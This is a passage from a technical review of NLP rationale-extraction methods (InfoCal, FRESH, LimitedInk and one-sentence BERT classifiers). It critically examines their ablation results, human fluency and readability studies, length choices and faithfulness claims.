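The modified language model meets the second condition exactly, because it gives every blank a probability of 0.5. But the two conditions don't guarantee that connected words get a lower penalty than the same number of scattered ones. For example, "stole an" and "stole iPhone" both have two tokens. The penalty is 0.69 − log p(an) for the connected pair and 0.69 + 0.69 for the pair with a gap, so the connected pair's penalty is lower only if the language model gives "an" a probability above 0.5. If that probability were 0.4, the pair with a gap would have the lower penalty, although both conditions would still hold.

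The proof also assumes that the selected words have high probabilities. One of its steps gives a positive lower bound to a quantity that can be negative, so the argument works only if those probabilities are high enough to outweigh the penalty for a blank. This is reasonable to expect for most words, because the language model learned to score real next words above random ones. The theorem is best read as describing what usually happens in predictable text. It also concerns only whether tokens are adjacent, a condition that even an incomplete phrase like "stole an" meets.

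### Beer reviews with and without the term

To measure what each part of InfoCal contributes, Sha and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time. They tuned every version to select 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The table gives token F1, with precision in brackets, both in percent.

| Version | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full InfoCal | 84.0 (98.5) | 61.7 (95.6) | 71.7 (89.6) |
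| HardKuma's penalty instead of the language model | 82.8 (97.9) | 58.5 (94.8) | 69.5 (89.4) |
| Neither | 65.0 (79.8) | 47.1 (87.1) | 60.4 (83.1) |
| Language model, but no comparison with the guider | 79.9 (97.3) | 50.5 (94.3) | 65.2 (89.6) |

Removing the fluency term from InfoCal lowers F1 by 19.0 points for appearance, 14.6 for smell and 11.3 for palate. Removing the comparison with the guider, InfoCal's other main innovation, lowers F1 less. Without any term that connects words, InfoCal scores lower on appearance than Lei and colleagues' system, which scored 71.2 in the same tests.

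Most of the gain is possible without the language model, though. HardKuma's penalty, which only counts expected switches, recovers 94% of the loss for appearance, 78% for smell and 81% for palate. The language model adds another 1.2, 3.2 and 2.2 points. These small additions may be one reason the language model hasn't replaced the simpler penalty. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) still lists penalties for length and gaps as a standard part of these systems, however the selector learns.

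The extra points are also the least certain part of the result. Precision with the language model is less than one point higher than with HardKuma's penalty on every aspect, so the advantage is almost entirely in recall, and the recall figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. Two selections with the same size and precision contain the same number of correct words, so they should have the same recall. Yet for smell, the original HardKuma system and InfoCal both select 7% of the words, and HardKuma has 96.8% precision and 31.5% recall while InfoCal has 95.6% precision and 45.6% recall. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, but averaging recall over individual reviews might, if HardKuma selects many words in some reviews and very few in others.

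The stopping rule also gave InfoCal a small advantage over the older systems. For each older system, Sha and colleagues picked the version with the best recall among those that reached that system's published precision. For InfoCal, they set the precision threshold 2% below the previous best, which allowed a version with higher recall but lower precision.

### Why connected words score well on this test

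Sha and colleagues take the drop in F1 as evidence that fluency matters. Much of the drop may instead come from the beer-review labels, which cover whole sentences, so the reference rationales are unbroken blocks of text.

Suppose a review has a ten-word sentence about smell, and four of its words carry the opinion. One selector picks those four and three opinion words from elsewhere in the review. Its F1 against the full sentence is 2 × 4 / (7 + 10) = 0.47. Another selector picks seven adjacent words from the sentence, including "the" and a comma, and gets 2 × 7 / (7 + 10) = 0.82. A term that keeps the selector in one place therefore raises the score even if the added words are useless as evidence. Seven scattered words from the same sentence would also get 0.82, so the ablation shows that favoring adjacent words helps the selector stay in the right sentence, but it does not directly measure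 fluency.

The test can't detect the fault that the language model was meant to correct, either. Sha and colleagues criticize Lei and colleagues' system for selecting "and" after "persistance" (the reviewer's spelling), and HardKuma for selecting "with" after "mouthfilling". In their view, each system selected the word only because it was next to a useful one. Both words are in sentences about the right aspect, so F1 counts them as correct.

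A dataset in which annotators marked separate words would be a better test. HateXplain is closer to this, but Sha and colleagues' comparison on it doesn't include InfoCal without its fluency term.

### Legal predictions hardly need it

The legal experiments use descriptions of Chinese criminal cases, with 113,536 cases in the smaller dataset and about 1.6 million in the larger. Nobody had marked rationales in either dataset, so the ablation instead compares how often the predictions are correct.

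| Dataset and version | Law articles | Charges | Terms of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, full InfoCal | 0.834 | 0.849 | 0.358 |
| Small, no fluency term | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.347 |
| Large, full InfoCal | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.556 |
| Large, no fluency term | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.563 |

Accuracy falls by at most 1.2 percentage points, and it rises slightly for penalties in the large dataset. The F1 scores for these predictions fall further in some cases, but accuracy is the safer guide because some of the F1 scores are higher than both the precision and the recall printed beside them, which is impossible. One example is full InfoCal's 0.786 for law articles on the small dataset.

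So the term makes a large difference to agreement with marked sentences in beer reviews and a small one to legal predictions. This could be because a predictor needs the informative words and does about as well without the connecting ones, but the term was also much weaker relative to the length term in the legal experiments. Its weight was again 0.005, while the weight on length rose from 0.0003 to 0.05. If the setting of 0.9 in the length term is the expected chance of skipping a token, which fits the 14% to 30% of tokens that InfoCal selected on the small dataset, then the penalty for one extra token was about 30 times the penalty for one stop. For the beer reviews, the penalty for a stop was larger than the penalty for a token. Removing the term at the legal settings may therefore have changed the selections very little.

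### Six students and three questions

Sha and colleagues had no marked rationales, so they relied on human judgement. They sampled 300 examples for each of the three legal tasks, shuffled the rationales, and asked six undergraduates at Peking University to score them for usefulness, completeness and fluency. Scores ran from 1 to 5, with intermediate values such as 3.2 allowed.

The fluency question was "How fluent do you think the selected rationale is?" The students then read that "He stole an iPhone in the room" was very fluent and should have a high score, while "stole iPhone room" was "just separated tokens" and should have a low one. The other two questions were whether the selected tokens were useful for explaining the "ground-truth label" (the correct answer) and whether they were enough to explain it. Each score had a description. The fluency descriptions are quoted below, and the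 others are paraphrased.

| Score | Usefulness | Completeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the tokens alone give away the correct label | the tokens alone give away the correct label | "Very fluent" |
| 4 | most tokens point to the label, several are unrelated | several related tokens are missing | "Highly fluent" |
| 3 | about half the tokens give some hint | about as many important tokens are missing as selected | "Partial fluent" |
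| 2 | almost all the tokens are useless | many important tokens are missing | "Very unfluent" |
| 1 | the tokens leave the rater confused about the label | every selected token is useless | "Nonsense" |

The next table gives the average scores. "Bernoulli" is Lei and colleagues' system.

| Task and quality | Bernoulli | HardKuma | InfoCal | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law articles, usefulness | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.72 | 0.81 |
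| Law articles, completeness | 2.46 | 3.21 | 3.78 | 0.79 |
| Law articles, fluency | 3.45 | 3.78 | 4.02 | 0.83 |
| Charges, usefulness | 3.67 | 4.01 | 4.65 | 0.92 |
| Charges, completeness | 2.35 | 3.26 | 3.89 | 0.85 |
| Charges, fluency | 3.45 | 3.44 | 4.23 | 0.87 |
| Terms of penalty, usefulness | 3.35 | 3.84 | 4.21 | 0.82 |
| Terms of penalty, completeness | 2.76 | 2.97 | 3.43 | 0.83 |
| Terms of penalty, fluency | 3.55 | 3.76 | 3.97 | 0.94 |

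The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for firm conclusions, and only completeness for law articles is slightly below that. The students therefore applied the scale in much the same way. High agreement doesn't prove that the scale measures fluency, since six people who learn from the same two examples may share the same misunderstanding.

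### Useful without being fluent, and the reverse

On law articles, Bernoulli and InfoCal are almost equally useful, at 4.71 and 4.72, but InfoCal is 0.57 points more fluent. On charges, HardKuma's rationales are about as fluent as Bernoulli's, at 3.44 and 3.45, but they are 0.34 points more useful and 0.91 points more complete. So the students did more than give one overall impression three times, and a system can improve on one quality without improving on another.

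These are averages for whole systems, so they don't show whether a fluent rationale tended to be more or less useful than a broken one from the same system. Completeness also differs in both comparisons. InfoCal's law rationales score 1.32 points higher on completeness than Bernoulli's, and fuller selections may seem more fluent because they leave less out. On the larger dataset, InfoCal selected 20% of the tokens for law articles and charges, while the other two systems selected 14%. If the rated cases came from that dataset, some of InfoCal's advantage could be due to length.

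The ratings also can't show that the language model made the rationales more fluent, because the students never rated InfoCal without its fluency term or with HardKuma's penalty in its place. InfoCal also differs from the other two systems in its guider and its length term. Since a stop was penalized so little at the legal settings, the guider may have improved fluency more than the language model did.

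None of the three systems produces truly scattered selections, which the instructions use as the bad example, since Lei and colleagues' system and HardKuma both penalize gaps. All nine fluency averages lie between 3.44 and 4.23, so the study compares fairly fluent rationales with slightly more fluent ones.

### Faults in the questions

The two fluency examples differ in length and completeness as well as grammar. "He stole an iPhone in the room" has seven words, and "stole iPhone room" has three. The shorter one leaves out who stole the phone and doesn't say whether the room was where the theft happened or something else he took. A rater could learn from this pair that fluent means long or complete. "Stole an iPhone" would have been a better contrast with "stole iPhone room", because it also has three words and differs mainly in being a phrase.

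The scale is uneven. Most people would find it hard to say whether "very fluent" or "highly fluent" is better. The scale drops from partly fluent at 3 to "very unfluent" at 2, with nothing for text that is only slightly broken. "Nonsense" concerns meaning more than grammar, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. These averages are reasonable for ranking the systems, but the 0.57-point gap between Bernoulli and InfoCal doesn't correspond to any definite amount of fluency.

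Tokens that reveal the correct label by themselves get a 5 on both the usefulness and completeness scales, so a rationale that earned 5 for usefulness for that reason should also have earned 5 for completeness. But Bernoulli's law rationales averaged 4.71 for usefulness and 2.46 for completeness. The students were probably following the middle of the scales, where usefulness resembles precision (how many of the selected tokens are relevant) and completeness resembles recall (how many of the relevant tokens the rationale includes).

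All the cases were in Chinese, which has no articles. A selector that skips "an" and "the" makes an English sentence less fluent, so the same kind of selection might get a lower fluency rating in English.

### Explaining the right answer is a different task

The students rated usefulness and completeness for the correct label, whatever InfoCal predicted. This matters most for terms of penalty, where InfoCal was right in only 35.8% of cases on the small dataset and 55.6% on the large one, yet its rationales still averaged 4.21 for usefulness. In many of those cases, the students must have been judging how well the selected words supported an answer that the model didn't give. Their ratings show whether the selector finds relevant passages, which is a kind of plausibility, but not why the model made its prediction. The fluency ratings don't involve the prediction.

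The extended paper also reports sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the legal tasks, which give evidence about the model itself. On the charges task, InfoCal has a comprehensiveness of 0.425, against 0.243 for Bernoulli and 0.312 for HardKuma, and the best sufficiency, −0.067. As on HateXplain, the scores come from different classifiers, so they are only loosely comparable.

Luo and colleagues, describing what appears to be InfoCal, say the guider makes the rationales faithful because it brings the vectors from the selection and the full text close together. The method only weakly supports this claim, because the discriminator receives a vector without the text it came from. It can check whether the vector resembles the guider's vectors, but not whether it matches the particular case. If the selector used a comma as a code for theft, the predictor could respond with a vector typical of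 theft cases, and the discriminator might not detect the code.

Later systems compare selections with full texts in other ways, such as DMR, which Yuan and colleagues mention and which aligns the internal features and the outputs. Yuan and colleagues also report that systems built on pretrained language models still tend to select poorer rationales than those built on older recurrent networks. InfoCal used recurrent networks throughout, so its results may not carry over to the models that most developers now use.

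Jacovi and Goldberg suggested giving the full-text model a larger role. *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes their proposal as a process in which the model first classifies the full text, and a selection then grows until it is enough to produce the same prediction. The rationale has to account for a decision the model has already made. In InfoCal, by contrast, the guider helps only during training, and the final prediction comes from the selector and predictor.

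In the ethical statement of *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration*, Sha and colleagues write that they don't currently guarantee that the explanations faithfully describe the model's decision-making, and that nobody should use the system for real legal judgments.

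## People given only the rationale: the effects of gaps and of length

The students who rated InfoCal's rationales never saw truly scattered ones, because all three systems in that study discourage gaps. Jain and colleagues used FRESH to compare scattered and connected rationales of equal length from the same texts. They tested how well classifiers and people could name the label from the rationale alone.

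### One set of scores, two ways to cut

FRESH scores tokens with one classifier, extracts a rationale, and trains a separate predictor on the rationales alone. Every model in these experiments was BERT or a close variant, and the scores came from either attention or gradients. BERT places a marker at the start of its input and classifies the text from that marker's representation, so the attention weight between the marker and a token can serve as the token's score.

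For the theft sentence with k = 3, the scattered or "top-k" cut gives "stole iPhone room" and the contiguous cut gives "stole an iPhone". In the experiments, k was a fixed share of each text. Where human rationales existed, Jain and colleagues set this share to the average length of those rationales, rounded to the nearest 10%. They also trained a separate network to imitate the cuts, but it didn't improve the results.

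### Gaps cost the predictor almost nothing

The table gives the predictor's F1, averaged over the labels. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and AGNews contains short news articles, each on one of four topics.

| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Attention, contiguous | Attention, top-k | Gradient, contiguous | Gradient, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | .90 | .81 | .81 | .70 | .68 |
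| AGNews | 20% | .94 | .88 | .91 | .85 | .86 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | .73 | .68 | .66 | .67 | .62 |
| Movies | 30% | .95 | .93 | .94 | .94 | .93 |
| MultiRC | 20% | .68 | .63 | .63 | .67 | .66 |

With attention scores, the top-k and contiguous cuts never differ by more than 0.03. The difference on AGNews is probably real, because the worst top-k run (.90) beat the best contiguous run (.89). On Evidence Inference, the contiguous runs ranged from .59 to .73, so a difference of 0.02 means little. The scoring method matters much more than the cut on SST, where switching from attention to gradients lowers performance by at least 0.11.

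For FRESH, the contiguous cut has the higher score in five of the table's ten comparisons and top-k in three, with two ties. Jain and colleagues write that top-k seems to do a bit better overall, but that isn't true of FRESH alone. Top-k did better on four of five datasets when they tested Lei and colleagues' system.

These predictors were trained on the same kind of fragment they later classified, so gaps were normal input for them. A classifier trained only on full texts may respond differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, compared the two cuts on classifiers of that kind, using four of the same datasets. Their sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are defined much like Carton and colleagues' normalized versions, so higher is better for both.

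| Dataset | Sufficiency, top-k | Sufficiency, contiguous | Comprehensiveness, top-k | Comprehensiveness, contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | .68 | .71 | .54 | .46 |
| AGNews | .37 | .41 | .28 | .17 |
| Evidence Inference | .43 | .85 | .80 | .55 |
| MultiRC | .12 | .07 | .42 | .47 |

On three of the four datasets, the contiguous rationale is more sufficient and less comprehensive. It is less comprehensive because cutting out one block leaves in place any evidence elsewhere in the text. The higher sufficiency suggests that gaps do affect these classifiers. Sufficiency nearly doubles on Evidence Inference, perhaps because the label depends on which treatment did better, and scattered words don't preserve that comparison.

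The comparison is imperfect because each figure comes from whichever scoring method did best in that setting, and the best method may differ between the two cuts. Still, the comparison limits what we can conclude from FRESH. Although a predictor can learn to do without connected text, a classifier without that training may lose a lot of confidence when the text has gaps.

### What the workers saw

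For the human study, Jain and colleagues had people do the predictor's task. They sampled 100 test items each from Movies and MultiRC and took rationales from the best-performing versions of FRESH and of Lei and colleagues' system. The best-performing version of FRESH may not be the attention version. They also used random text of the same length. All three kinds of rationale came in a contiguous and a scattered form. They used human-marked rationales as a reference.

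Three crowd workers saw each rationale and did three things:

1. They chose a label. For Movies this was positive or negative. For MultiRC they saw a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct.
2. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4.
3. They answered the question "How easy is the passage to read and understand?" on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

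InfoCal's raters had instead judged how fluent the rationale was, and the two questions can have different answers for the same text.

FRESH's question also combines ease of reading with ease of understanding, so a low rating could mean that the text had gaps or that it left out context. Workers gave this rating last, so those who had struggled to choose a label may have rated the passage lower for that reason.

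Accuracy in the tables below is the share of the 100 items that a majority of the three workers labeled correctly. "Lei" is Lei and colleagues' system, which Jain and colleagues rebuilt with BERT and restricted to rationales of the same length as FRESH's.

| Movies | Accuracy | Confidence (1–4) | Readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .99 | 3.44 | 3.82 |
| Random, contiguous | .84 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
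| Random, scattered | .65 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| Lei, contiguous | .88 | 3.39 | 4.17 |
| Lei, scattered | .84 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| FRESH, contiguous | .92 | 3.31 | 3.88 |
| FRESH, scattered | .87 | 3.23 | 3.63 |

| MultiRC | Accuracy | Confidence (1–4) | Readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, contiguous | .65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | .58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
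| Lei, contiguous | .57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei, scattered | .66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, contiguous | .69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | .65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

The contiguous version is more readable in all six pairs. The average readability scores are fairly precise, since standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.9 over 100 items give standard errors below 0.1. The accuracy scores are much less precise. A score of .65 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

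### Random text can be as readable as a human rationale

On Movies, workers rated random blocks of text about as readable (3.80) as the passages that people had marked as evidence (3.82). They were much more accurate with the marked passages (.99 against .84), so their readability ratings evidently didn't depend much on whether the text contained the evidence. They found contiguous rationales from Lei and colleagues' system more readable (4.17) than the marked passages, probably because annotators often marked several separate phrases in a review.

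The random blocks were long, which helps explain their accuracy of .84. The test reviews average about 795 tokens, so a 30% block is about 240 tokens, and many passages of that length in a film review will reveal the writer's opinion. The same number of words scattered at random gave an accuracy of only .65.

Gaps therefore lowered people's scores by 19 points when the words were random, but by only 5 with FRESH and 4 with Lei and colleagues' system. This is probably because the systems select words such as "boring", which express an opinion by themselves, while a random word usually needs its neighbours to do so. If so, good selection can offset much of the effect of gaps, at least when the task is to recognize praise or criticism.

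FRESH's scattered rationales for Movies are also surprisingly readable, at 3.63 against 2.07 for random scattered words. Opinion words may be easier to understand. FRESH's high-scoring tokens may also often be neighbours, since the top-k cut doesn't force tokens apart. When a rule picks 30% of tokens at random, the average unbroken run is 1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 tokens long. If FRESH's runs were longer than that, its "scattered" rationales were less scattered than the random ones. Jain and colleagues don't report the number of gaps, so we can't separate the two explanations.

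### Readability falls more than accuracy

On MultiRC, gaps reduce the readability of FRESH's rationales from 3.68 to 2.50, while the workers' accuracy falls only from .69 to .65. This small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that people can work around gaps they dislike, because the workers were not learning much from either version.

In the MultiRC test data, 57% of items have the same label, so always giving that answer would score about .57. Accuracy falls from 12 points above this baseline to 8, a loss of a third of the advantage. People also did no better with FRESH's scattered rationales than with a random block of text (.65 for both).

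Workers could also answer some questions from general knowledge. In one item, the question is what the only difference is between a reflection in a mirror and the actual image, and the proposed answer is "It is exactly the same". Most people would reject that answer without reading the passage.

The Movies results are better evidence because people did well with both versions. Accuracy falls from .92 to .87 and readability from 3.88 to 3.63. These drops are small, which is consistent with the scattered version having fewer gaps than its name suggests.

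### More readable, more confident and less accurate

With Lei and colleagues' system on MultiRC, the contiguous rationales scored higher than the scattered ones for readability (3.63 versus 2.19) but lower for accuracy (.57 versus .66). An accuracy of .57 is no better than always giving the more common answer would achieve.

A MultiRC question often requires information from more than one sentence. The test passages average 290 tokens, so a 20% rationale has about 58, and a single block of that length may contain only part of the evidence. Scattered words can come from every relevant sentence. However, a difference of 9 items in 100 could be due to chance, and FRESH's results on the same dataset show a slight difference in the opposite direction.

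In the random, Lei and FRESH rows for MultiRC, workers were more confident when the text was contiguous, but not reliably more accurate. Their confidence was between 2.78 and 2.90 for contiguous text and between 2.45 and 2.60 for scattered text. Their accuracy overlapped, at .57 to .69 for contiguous text and .58 to .66 for scattered text. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge illustrates this risk with fluent explanations, although the workers here were judging an answer to a reading question, not a model's reasoning.

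Jain and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can occur together but don't have to. The study supports the second point well, because every FRESH rationale has the same guarantee about what the predictor received, yet the rationales' readability ranges from 2.50 to 3.88.

### LimitedInk: setting the length in advance

FRESH's human study kept the length fixed for each dataset and varied the gaps. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, varied the length instead. Many systems select as few words as the predictor needs, assuming that a short rationale is easier for people to understand. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this assumption on people, and that a very short rationale may leave out something essential. In one of their examples, a selector keeps "life affirming" but drops the "not"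 before it.

They built a selector-predictor system called LimitedInk, which aims for a chosen number of tokens, k. It controls the length in four steps:

1. The selector reads the whole text and scores every token.
2. The system makes k random draws based on these scores. Each draw puts nearly all its weight on one token, but not quite all, so training can still calculate the effect of small changes.
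3. For each token, the mask takes the largest weight from any of the k draws. Two draws can land on the same token, so the mask may select fewer than k tokens.
4. A penalty corrects the length. The system sorts the mask values from low to high and adds up their differences from an ideal list, which has zeros followed by exactly k ones.

Suppose k is 3 and the mask for the seven words of the theft sentence is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). Sorting the mask gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9), and the ideal list is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The differences add up to 1.0. Because sorting discards the positions, any mask with exactly three ones gets a penalty of 0, whether or not the three tokens are adjacent.

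LimitedInk also uses the usual contiguity penalty. In a test on film reviews, removing this penalty lowered the predictor's F1 from .90 to .81. Preferring connected text seems to have helped the predictor here, whereas in FRESH it made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues don't say how much these scores varied between training runs.

Five versions of LimitedInk were trained to keep 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. Each version learned its own selection, so a 20% rationale might not include all the words in the 10% rationale for the same review.

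### A baseline with the same number of pieces

For the human study, Shen and colleagues sampled 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Each review had ten versions, one from LimitedInk and one random version at each of five lengths. Each random version consisted of several random spans, rather than one long block or a set of single words, and matched LimitedInk's average total length and number of spans. This makes it a better baseline than either kind of random text in the FRESH study, because LimitedInk can't beat it just by having fewer gaps.

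A worker who saw two versions of the same review could combine them, so the researchers divided 200 workers into ten groups and never showed a group the same review twice. Each task contained five reviews, one at each length. A random number of dots replaced the hidden words so that workers couldn't guess how long the review was. 110 workers took part and completed 1,169 tasks. They judged whether each review was positive or negative and rated their confidence, but they didn't rate readability.

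At 10% length, workers guessed the label correctly 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random text. Shen and colleagues fairly describe the shortest rationales as no better than random text, but the difference is too small to conclude that they were worse. The completed tasks come to about 585 answers for each version at each length, and even if every answer were independent, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of about 3 points.

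The paper does report a significant difference at this length (p = 0.02), but the test compares which labels people gave, not how often they were right. The paper codes positive as 1 and negative as 2, and reports an average of 1.24 with a standard deviation of 0.71 for LimitedInk. With only those two values, the standard deviation could be no more than about 0.43. The interface also let people mark a review as empty, and the calculation may have included those answers.

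### More words help until about 40%

At greater lengths, LimitedInk has a clear advantage. The table gives the workers' F1 for negative and positive reviews.

| Share of review shown | LimitedInk, negative | LimitedInk, positive | Random, negative | Random, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | .67 | .74 | .64 | .71 |
| 30% | .75 | .79 | .66 | .75 |
| 40% | .80 | .81 | .70 | .71 |
| 50% | .78 | .85 | .70 | .79 |

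Averaged over the two labels, LimitedInk's score rises by 0.065 when the rationale grows from 20% to 30% of the review, by 0.035 from 30% to 40%, and by only 0.01 from 40% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suggest that people have most of the information they need at about 40%, and note that earlier systems usually selected between 10% and 30% of these reviews.

People don't necessarily need 40% of the text. In the FRESH study, workers reached an accuracy of .99 with human rationales, which cover about 31% of a review in the test data. The studies aren't directly comparable, partly because Jain and colleagues used the majority answer of three workers, which is usually more accurate than a single answer. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the levelling off near 40% has more to do with what LimitedInk selects than with a limit on what people can learn from a short text.

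The 10% rationales were also not very short in absolute terms. Film reviews in this dataset average more than 770 tokens, so the shortest rationales averaged nearly 80 tokens and the 40% rationales about 310. The study therefore doesn't show whether three words are enough to explain a seven-word sentence.

A fixed share can also be too small for a short text. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example "It's just incredibly dull", from SST. With a limit of 20%, the rationale is only "incredibly", which doesn't show whether the opinion is good or bad. When they raised the limit to 40%, their method selected "incredibly dull", which is both more fluent and more informative.

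They propose choosing the length separately for each text, by trying every length up to a limit and keeping the one at which removing the rationale changes the model's output most. On SST and AGNews, the average rationale shrank from 20% to 16% of the text. The shorter rationales were often more comprehensive but usually less sufficient. Part of the improvement in comprehensiveness is to be expected, since the method picks the length using almost the same measurement.

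Varying the length doesn't always help a predictor, though. Jain and colleagues also tried dividing a total number of tokens across the whole dataset, so that some texts had longer rationales than others. With contiguous rationales, average F1 was lower than with fixed lengths in all ten comparisons, by up to 0.043. They report no significant difference, but their table gives p-values below 0.05 for five of the ten.

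Neither human study varies both gaps and length in the same experiment. Researchers would need to do so to find out whether people learn more from the words such as "an" and "the" that take up some of a contiguous rationale's limited length, or from the same number of extra content words. It would also help to measure reading time, which neither study reports, because a longer connected passage might take less time to read than a shorter list of fragments.

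### The true label and the model's label

Both studies measure how well people can guess a label, which can be either the correct label for the text or the label the model gave it. Only guesses about the model's label can show whether people can predict the model's behavior.

The classifier that predicts theft whenever a text mentions an iPhone would give "iPhone" as its rationale for "He bought an iPhone in the room". Someone who sees only that word can't tell whether the true label is theft. But after a few examples, they could learn that the classifier always predicts theft when the rationale is "iPhone", and would then guess its answer correctly every time. A longer, more readable rationale such as "He bought an iPhone" would make the true label clearer, but could make the classifier's answer harder to guess.

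Jain and colleagues quote a 2016 definition by Kim and colleagues that calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly predict its result. In their own study, however, Jain and colleagues asked people to predict the true label. The study therefore shows how much evidence about the text survives in the rationale, not how well people could predict the predictor's output.

The difference between the labels matters most when the model makes many mistakes. On MultiRC, workers were right on 69 of 100 items with FRESH's contiguous rationales, and the best predictor had an F1 of .67. If we treat that as 67 correct answers in 100, the workers and the predictor could have agreed on anywhere from 36 to 98 items, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. On Movies, workers were right on 92 items and the best predictor on about 94, so they must have agreed on at least 86. The study's accuracy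 figures are therefore a reasonable substitute for agreement with the model on Movies, but not on MultiRC.

Shen and colleagues asked workers whether each film review was positive or negative, and used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the model's label always matched the correct one. They describe their results as accuracy in predicting the model's label, but someone who understood the review and knew nothing about the model would have done just as well as someone who understood both. The study shows that the shortest rationales often fail to convey a review's sentiment, but it can't show whether people could recognize when the model was about to make a mistake.

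A test of that would have to include the model's mistakes, explicitly ask participants for the model's answer, and have a comparison group that reads the full text without a rationale. When a model is right about 94% of the time on film reviews, anyone who gives each review's true sentiment will match the model about 94% of the time without any explanation, so only the remaining 6% or so of reviews can show whether the rationale helped.

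Even a perfect score on such a test would not prove that people understand the model's reasons. If the predictor used only the number of words, as in the code that Zheng and colleagues constructed, a reader who saw "stole an iPhone" would still correctly guess the model's answer, "theft", but from the meaning of the words rather than their number.

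## Whole sentences instead of words: selecting them and rewriting them

Even a contiguous selection can start or stop partway through a phrase. A system can avoid this by selecting only whole sentences, or its selection can be rewritten as readable text. Both methods usually produce grammatical explanations, but rewriting removes the guarantee that the reader sees the text the predictor used.

### Choosing a sentence without marked examples

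Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a classifier that answers from a single sentence. It learns which sentence to use from texts and their correct labels alone:

1. The system splits the text into sentences. If the task includes a claim or a question, it attaches that to each sentence, and adds one candidate that has no sentence at all.
2. BERT reads each candidate separately and gives every label a raw score.
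3. The highest of these scores is the candidate's confidence, c_i.
4. Training converts the confidences into weights that add up to 1, and minimizes the weighted error:

w_i = exp(c_i / τ) / Σ exp(c_j / τ)

loss = Σ w_i l_i

Here l_i is the error the model makes when it answers from candidate i alone. After training, the model picks the candidate with the highest confidence and gives that candidate's top label as its answer.

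Suppose a case report has three sentences. Answering from "He stole an iPhone in the room" gives an error of 0.1, and answering from either of the others gives 0.7. With τ = 1 and confidences of 4, 1 and 1, the theft sentence gets a weight of 0.91 and the loss is 0.15. If one of the other sentences had the confidence of 4 instead, the loss would be 0.67. Training therefore raises the confidence of sentences that lead to the right label. A larger τ spreads the weight more evenly, so at τ = 3 the theft sentence would get a weight of only 0.58.

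The network scores each sentence without seeing the others, so it can't infer the label from one sentence and then encode it by selecting another. But as Glockner and colleagues point out, the model may not have used everything in the sentence it selected.

### Why it works for facts and fails on reviews

The table compares this model with an ordinary BERT classifier that reads the full text, and with a version that also trained on sentences marked by people. All scores are percentages.

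| Dataset | Full text, task F1 | One sentence, task F1 | One sentence, IOU F1 | With marked sentences, task F1 | With marked sentences, IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 75.6 | 90.7 | 87.3 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 | 65.2 | 21.4 | 67.4 | 46.1 |
| Movies | 90.1 | 53.3 | 3.2 | 85.6 | 7.0 |

On FEVER, the model performs almost as well when it reads only one sentence of an article. For example, one claim in the dataset is that Joan Crawford had four marriages, and the sentence "Crawford married four times" in her article is enough to verify it. FEVER's annotators also marked whole sentences, so the model gets a perfect span match whenever it selects the right sentence.

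Film reviews are different because they usually contain both praise and criticism. Glockner and colleagues show part of a negative review in which four sentences in a row praise the actors or the plot, and the next says that the film "ultimately fails". During training, the model has to predict "negative" from each of these sentences separately. It must either learn that praise can mean "negative" or become less confident when a sentence contains praise. Either way, it gets worse at recognizing positive reviews. On the development data, it found 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones.

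Many reviews contain a sentence that gives the overall verdict, since the version trained on marked sentences also reads only one sentence per review and reaches a task F1 of 85.6. The harder problem is finding that sentence without marked examples, especially with only 1,600 training reviews.

The IOU F1 of 3.2 makes the failure look worse than it is. People marked an average of 8.7 passages per training review, so a model that matched one perfectly and selected nothing else would have a recall of about 11% and an F1 of about 21%. The marked passages are also often shorter than a sentence, so a match is less likely. That is why IOU F1 is only 7.0 even for the version that classifies most reviews correctly.

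### A readable sentence that explains little

Every MultiRC question in the training data needs at least two sentences of evidence, yet the model does nearly as well with one sentence as BERT does with the whole passage. Glockner and colleagues found that the model relied heavily on word overlap, tending to accept a proposed answer if it shared many words with the selected sentence.

In one example, the question is what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and the proposed answer is "reading". The model correctly rejects this answer and selects the sentence "Max and Mary would go on all sorts of adventures together" as its rationale. The rationale is fluent and is the only sentence the model used, but it gives a reader no reason to reject the answer. The model seems to have rejected the answer because it found no sentence supporting it, and a single selected sentence can't show that support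 is missing.

The attached claim can also influence the decision. On a FEVER test set designed so that the label can't be guessed from the claim's wording, the one-sentence model's F1 was only 65.1, close to BERT's 64.5, so both models probably got some of their answers on the ordinary test from the claim's wording. Showing the selected sentence without the claim would hide part of what the model used.

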